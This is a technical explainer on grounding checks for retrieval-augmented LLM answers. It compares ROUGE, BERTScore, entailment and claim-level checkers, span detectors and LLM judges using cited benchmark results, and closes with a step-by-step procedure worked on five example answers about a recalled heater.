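A large gap between the two metrics is sometimes taken as a sign of good paraphrasing. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' answers to 11,515 Reddit questions with summaries of the human replies. The study used no retrieval and did not label the answers as true or false.

| Model | ROUGE-1 F1 | BERTScore F1 |
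|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 9.13 | 83.29 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14.28 | 83.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.81 | 84.03 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.97 | 84.83 |

They conclude that the models keep the meaning of the human replies while changing the words. The BERTScore figures are weak evidence for this because they use RoBERTa-large, which typically gives unrelated sentences about 83 on this scale, and the answers score barely above that. An entailment model classified 86% to 90% of the answers as neither following from the summaries nor contradicting them. The two metrics rank the four models in the same order, so they differ here only in scale.

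## When can each metric be trusted for a grounding check?

ROUGE and BERTScore measure how closely an answer resembles the context, so they are useful for a grounding check only when supported answers resemble the context more closely than unsupported ones do. This depends mostly on how the system is supposed to write its answers.

### Where overlap precision helps

Overlap precision, the share of the answer's words that occur in the best-matching passage, works best when answers should quote the passage or stay close to it, as in tools that look up contract clauses or dosing instructions. Answers in these systems rarely contain words that the passage lacks, so an answer with many of them deserves a check. ROUGE-2 precision is also worth computing because ROUGE-1 ignores word order and can't detect swapped roles like those in Answer C.

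Overlap precision is also a quick way to flag answers whose content may come from outside the retrieved passages. If an answer shares almost no words with any passage, the model may have answered from its training, or the search may have fetched the wrong document. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) used ROUGE in a similar way to build TRIVIA+, a benchmark of answers to questions with supplied documents. It kept only questions on which one LLM's answer scored below 0.1 against the known right answer, so that annotators would see more hallucinations. Only 35% of the answers in the finished benchmark are unfaithful, so a low score is a reason to check an answer but not enough to reject it.

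Overlap precision is unreliable when an answer paraphrases its source freely, as in Answer A, or is written in a different language. If a system answers English questions from German documents, little besides names and digits will match, and a perfect answer will score close to zero.

### Where BERTScore helps

BERTScore is better suited to measuring how close a text is to a human-written answer or translation, especially as an average over many outputs. Zhang and colleagues designed and tested it for that purpose.

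Even there, BERTScore doesn't always beat ROUGE. In *RagChecker*, Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked annotators which answer was better in each of 280 pairs from retrieval systems. The table gives the correlation between these preferences and the differences in score. ROUGE-L and BERTScore compared each answer with a known correct answer, so this tested answer quality, not faithfulness.

| Measure | Correctness | Completeness | Overall |
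|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| BERTScore | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| RagChecker (checks separate claims) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| A second annotator | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

BERTScore can't certify a number, a name or a negation, because one wrong token barely changes the average.

Results from OTAlign, a related method that pairs the words of two texts, suggest that word matching is poor at locating unsupported text. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) tested it on RAGTruth, where people had marked the unsupported parts of LLM answers and summaries. The test counted any word in the LLM's output without a partner as hallucinated. Precision was 8.9% on answers and 4.5% on summaries. The marked parts made up 5.4% and 2.9% of the text, so flagging words at random would have given precision less than four percentage points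 lower.

### Choosing between answers is an easier task

In one recent study, word overlap did slightly better than embeddings at far lower cost. Kook, So and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, worked with search agents, which are LLMs that run searches and open documents over several turns. They ran each agent eight times on every question and let the eight attempts vote on the answer. Each vote had a weight. If P is the set of different words in an attempt's final answer, without stopwords, and D is the set of words in one document that the attempt retrieved, then:

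weight = the largest value of |P ∩ D| / |P| over all retrieved documents

This is nearly ROUGE-1 precision against the best passage, except that repeated words count once. For comparison, the researchers replaced the overlap with the cosine similarity between single embeddings of the answer and each document. The table shows the percentage of questions that each vote got right.

| Test | Simple majority | Embedding similarity | Word overlap |
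|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B on multi-step Wikipedia questions | 82.0 | 83.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B with a weaker search engine | 38.7 | 42.0 | 44.0 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch with a weaker search engine | 58.7 | 60.0 | 61.3 |

Each test apparently had about 150 questions, so overlap beat the embeddings by only two or three questions each time. The difference in cost is much clearer. Overlap took about 0.3 milliseconds per attempt on one processor thread, and the embeddings needed roughly 100,000 times as much computing. (The study didn't test BERTScore, which compares tokens instead of whole texts.)

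Overlap distinguished right answers from wrong ones mainly through digits and names. Average overlap was higher for right answers by 0.145 on tokens with digits, 0.092 on capitalised names and only 0.010 on common words. Embeddings tend to represent rare tokens such as numbers and names less distinctly.

A grounding check is harder than the vote. The vote only needs the right answer to score higher than other answers to the same question, so it doesn't need a threshold that works across questions. The vote also counts success as matching the known right answer, which measures correctness rather than faithfulness. And the overlap score mostly indicated whether the agent had found the right documents. Attempts with right answers had retrieved an average of 94% of the documents known to hold the evidence, compared with 31% for attempts with wrong answers.

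Kook and colleagues also compared each answer with the documents from a different attempt at the same question. The gap in overlap between right and wrong answers stayed at 0.080, so the score was hardly sensitive to whether an answer's own documents supported it.

The vote makes the kind of mistakes that matter most for grounding. In the largest test, at least one attempt was right on 616 questions, and the vote missed the right answer on 26 of them. In 24 of those cases, a wrong attempt had found documents on the right topic but drawn the wrong conclusion from them. A grounding check often faces this situation, because retrieved passages are usually on topic. The method also lost its advantage when the agents had to answer with a single name, because the score then tests only whether that name occurs in a document.

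### Reading the two scores together

The table below uses precision against the best-matching passage. "High" and "low" are relative to each score's usual range on the same system, because 0.85 is a high ROUGE score but can be a low BERTScore.

| ROUGE | BERTScore | Likely causes | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A copy or near copy, possibly with a wrong date, a negation, swapped roles or a missing condition | Numbers, names, words such as "not" and "if", and who did what |
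| Low | High | A faithful paraphrase, or an invention on the same topic | Every claim separately, because the scores can't settle it |
| High | Low | Chance matches with common words in a long context, or a context that BERTScore cut off at its token limit | The context length, then both scores again for single sentences |
| Low | Low | Content from elsewhere, a refusal, an answer in another language, or a heavily restructured paraphrase | Whether the answer is a refusal and whether the search found the right passage, then the claims |

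To see why low ROUGE with high BERTScore settles nothing, compare Answer A with an invented sentence:

- "The firm withdrew the appliance once a pair had gone up in flames."
- "The firm redesigned the appliance once a pair had leaked in storage."

ROUGE-1 precision is 0.23 for the first sentence and 0.25 for the second. BERTScore would probably rate the first only a little higher, because the two sentences share most of their words and the rest are all plausible in a description of a faulty product. Their scores therefore fall in the same cell of the table, although only the first sentence is faithful.

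### Entailment models and claim checking

Entailment models did better than ROUGE and BERTScore in *TRUE*, but they typically learn from pairs of single sentences, so they can struggle when the passage is long or the answer makes several claims.

In RagChecker, a claim-level checker, an LLM (Llama 3 70B) splits the answer into claims, then decides for each one whether a retrieved passage supports it. Faithfulness is the share of claims that are supported. The answers Ru and colleagues tested averaged 9 to 12 claims. Checking each of 12 claims against each of five passages takes 60 decisions, plus the work of extracting the claims.

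Verification tends to be weaker than claim extraction. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) tested RefChecker, the software that RagChecker is built on, with 968 claims from 152 legal answers. RefChecker extracted claims very well, but its verdicts on claims that experts had already approved were less reliable, especially for contradictions.

Muhamed argues that an early mistake in a multi-step check carries over into later steps, and proposes using a single prompt to ask an LLM for a score from 0 to 100. This score distinguished better retrieval systems from worse ones about as well as RagChecker's faithfulness score did, with much less computing. The comparison used average scores for whole systems, so it doesn't show which method judges a single answer better.

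Some claims need evidence from more than one place. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer saying that verified new users can extend their free trial by seven days. One sentence in the context limits the offer to verified new users, and another, further down, gives the seven days. A checker that reads only short stretches of text won't find support for the full claim in any of them. The paper's method therefore checks each claim against short overlapping stretches and then against the whole context. On 408 answers and summaries from RAGTruth with improved labels, it found hallucinations with a precision of 0.845 and a recall of 0.718. Its F1 was 0.776, compared with 0.424 for the best existing method tested.

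### Span detectors and LLM judges

A span detector marks the unsupported words in an answer. LettuceDetect does this with a small encoder, trained on RAGTruth, that labels each token as supported or unsupported. The table compares trained detectors with LLM judges on RAGTruth's question-answering task. Precision and recall measure how well each check identifies the answers that annotators marked as hallucinated.

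| Check | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, one prompt | 30.1% | 97.5% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, claim by claim | 35.0% | 92.5% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a database | 42.8% | 92.5% | 58.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, one prompt | 48.2% | 85.6% | 61.7% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on RAGTruth | 64.4% | 70.0% | 67.1% |
| LettuceDetect-large, trained on RAGTruth | 65.9% | 75.0% | 70.2% |
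| RAG-HAT (Llama 3 8B), trained on RAGTruth | 76.5% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The Claude and Mistral results come from Chen and colleagues. The others come from Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*. In their database method, Gemini turns the passages into tables and then queries the tables to check the answer. They inspected 150 documents by hand and found that the tables captured everything in about 85% of the documents.

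Gemini with a single prompt caught almost every hallucination, but it flagged more than half of all the answers, while annotators had found hallucinations in fewer than one in five. The trained detectors look better partly because they learned from the same annotators' labels. On TRIVIA+, the Claude judge had a slightly higher F1 than the trained Mistral model (0.694 against 0.663). Both scored lower on contexts longer than 5,000 characters (0.621 for the judge and 0.504 for Mistral).

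Span detectors are less accurate at pointing to the exact words. Yamada and Arase measured a character-level F1 of 64.4% for LettuceDetect on answers and 44.6% on summaries. Their own detector also shows the related words in the source. In a sample checked by hand, it misjudged 32 of 41 words that contradicted the source, compared with 12 of 71 words that added unsupported information. The wrong month in Answer B contradicts the source.

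### Errors in the labels

Some of the judges' false alarms are probably real hallucinations that the annotators missed. When researchers re-annotated those 408 RAGTruth examples, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues relabelled a larger part of RAGTruth and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as in the original labels.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in two sets of news summaries. Judgments by GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the original labels on 86% to 89% of summaries. Where both models' judgments contradicted the label, two reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time in one set and 87% in the other. The reviewers could read the models' explanations, which may have swayed them. The 89% is also less impressive than it looks, because it comes from SummEval, where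 approving every summary would score 82%.

### What a claim check costs and misses

Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, compared an expensive check with a cheap one on 495 claims that people had labelled. The claims came in equal numbers from 11 datasets, including RAGTruth. The expensive check was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a short prompt. The cheap one was Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but writes no text. (Both researchers work at CustomGPT.ai, which sells retrieval systems.)

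| | GPT-6 Astra | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Unsupported claims that it approved | 14.1% | 23.2% |
| Supported claims that it rejected | 26.6% | 18.2% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $8.93 | $0.05 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones. By that measure the two models are level, yet Jev let through far more unsupported claims. For a grounding check, the second row of the table matters more than the first. (The third row follows from other figures in the paper.)

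False rejections add up when an answer contains many claims and the system flags the answer if any one of them fails. If GPT-6 Astra rejected 26.6% of supported claims independently of one another, a faithful answer with ten claims would pass only 0.734¹⁰, or about 5%, of the time. The true pass rate is probably much higher, because real errors cluster, some of the labels are wrong, and these benchmark claims may be harder than those in an ordinary system. Even so, it is worth checking which claim failed before blocking the whole answer.

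Checking 10,000 answers with ten claims each would cost about $890 with GPT-6 Astra and $5 with Jev. Do Rosario and Atef also tried checking claims with Jev first and sending only the uncertain cases to GPT-6 Astra. This combination reached 74.1% balanced accuracy at $2.92 per 1,000 claims, but it still approved 19.2% of unsupported claims. Sending the same share of claims to GPT-6 Astra at random worked about as well, so Jev's probabilities were not much help in choosing which claims to send.

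### A procedure for the heater answers

A developer can combine these checks, running the ones that need the least compute first. The table shows them applied to the heater passage, "The company recalled the heater in March after two units caught fire." The last column gives the result a reliable claim check should return.

| Answer | Numbers, dates and names | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-2 precision | Claim check |
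|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (paraphrase) | No mismatch | 0.23 | 0 | All claims supported |
| B (wrong month) | "May" is not in the passage | 0.92 | 0.82 | The month is contradicted |
| C (swapped roles) | No mismatch | 1.00 | 0.73 | The company did not catch fire |
| D (added injury) | "one" is not in the passage | 0.80 | 0.79 | No support for the injury |
| E (negation) | No mismatch | 0.92 | 0.83 | The recall did happen |

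**1. A program can check that each number, date and name in the answer appears in the passage.** It first converts them to a common form, so that "two", "2" and "a pair" count as the same number. This check flags Answers B and D. It also separates Answer B from the faithful version that only replaces "company" with "firm", although the two have identical ROUGE scores.

A long context could well contain "May" in an unrelated sentence, so the program should search only the sentences that the answer draws on. Some mismatches are legitimate, such as a total that the model added up correctly or a height converted from feet to metres. A mismatch should therefore lead to a closer check, unless the system is supposed to copy its figures unchanged.

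**2. Overlap precision against the best passage.** No ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2 threshold separates Answer A from the others in the right direction, so the score only decides where an answer goes next. A whole sentence copied word for word can skip the claim check if its pronouns and linking words still make sense. A partial copy still needs the check because it may have lost a condition. An answer with a very low score, like Answer A, goes to the claim check with a note that it is a paraphrase, a refusal or material from elsewhere.

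**3. The remaining answers go to a claim-level check.** This is the only step that catches Answers C and E or can clear Answer A. For Answer C, it would check the claims that two units recalled the heater and that the company caught fire, neither of which the passage supports.

**4. Setting thresholds on a labelled sample from the same system.** The overlap score and any checker that returns a probability both need a threshold. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that Jev's probabilities ranked hallucinations fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.82, but that a cutoff of 0.5 did not carry over from one dataset to the next. Across the ten kinds of AI failure tested, choosing the threshold on ten labelled examples helped where Jev flagged too few failures, but lowered F1 by 0.025 on the datasets with the most reliable labels.

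People should do the labelling, preferably two per answer. The annotators of TRIVIA+ were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. Labels from an LLM can make an LLM judge look far better than it is. Chen and colleagues tested a Claude judge with a few examples in its prompt, and its F1 was 0.929 against labels from an LLM but 0.692 against the human labels.

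The developer should choose the threshold on one part of the sample and measure errors on another. The combined check had a balanced accuracy of 75.8% when Do Rosario and Atef tuned and tested it on the same claims, and 74.1% when they used separate claims for tuning and testing.

The sample also has to contain enough unfaithful answers. If one answer in ten is unfaithful, 200 random answers include about 20. A check that misses three of those has a miss rate of 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 38%. With 100 unfaithful answers and 15 misses, the interval is 9% to 24%. Adding answers with low overlap is an easy way to find more unfaithful ones, but few of them will contain errors that keep the passage's wording, like the wrong month in Answer B. The number of such errors that get through should therefore be estimated from the random part of the sample.
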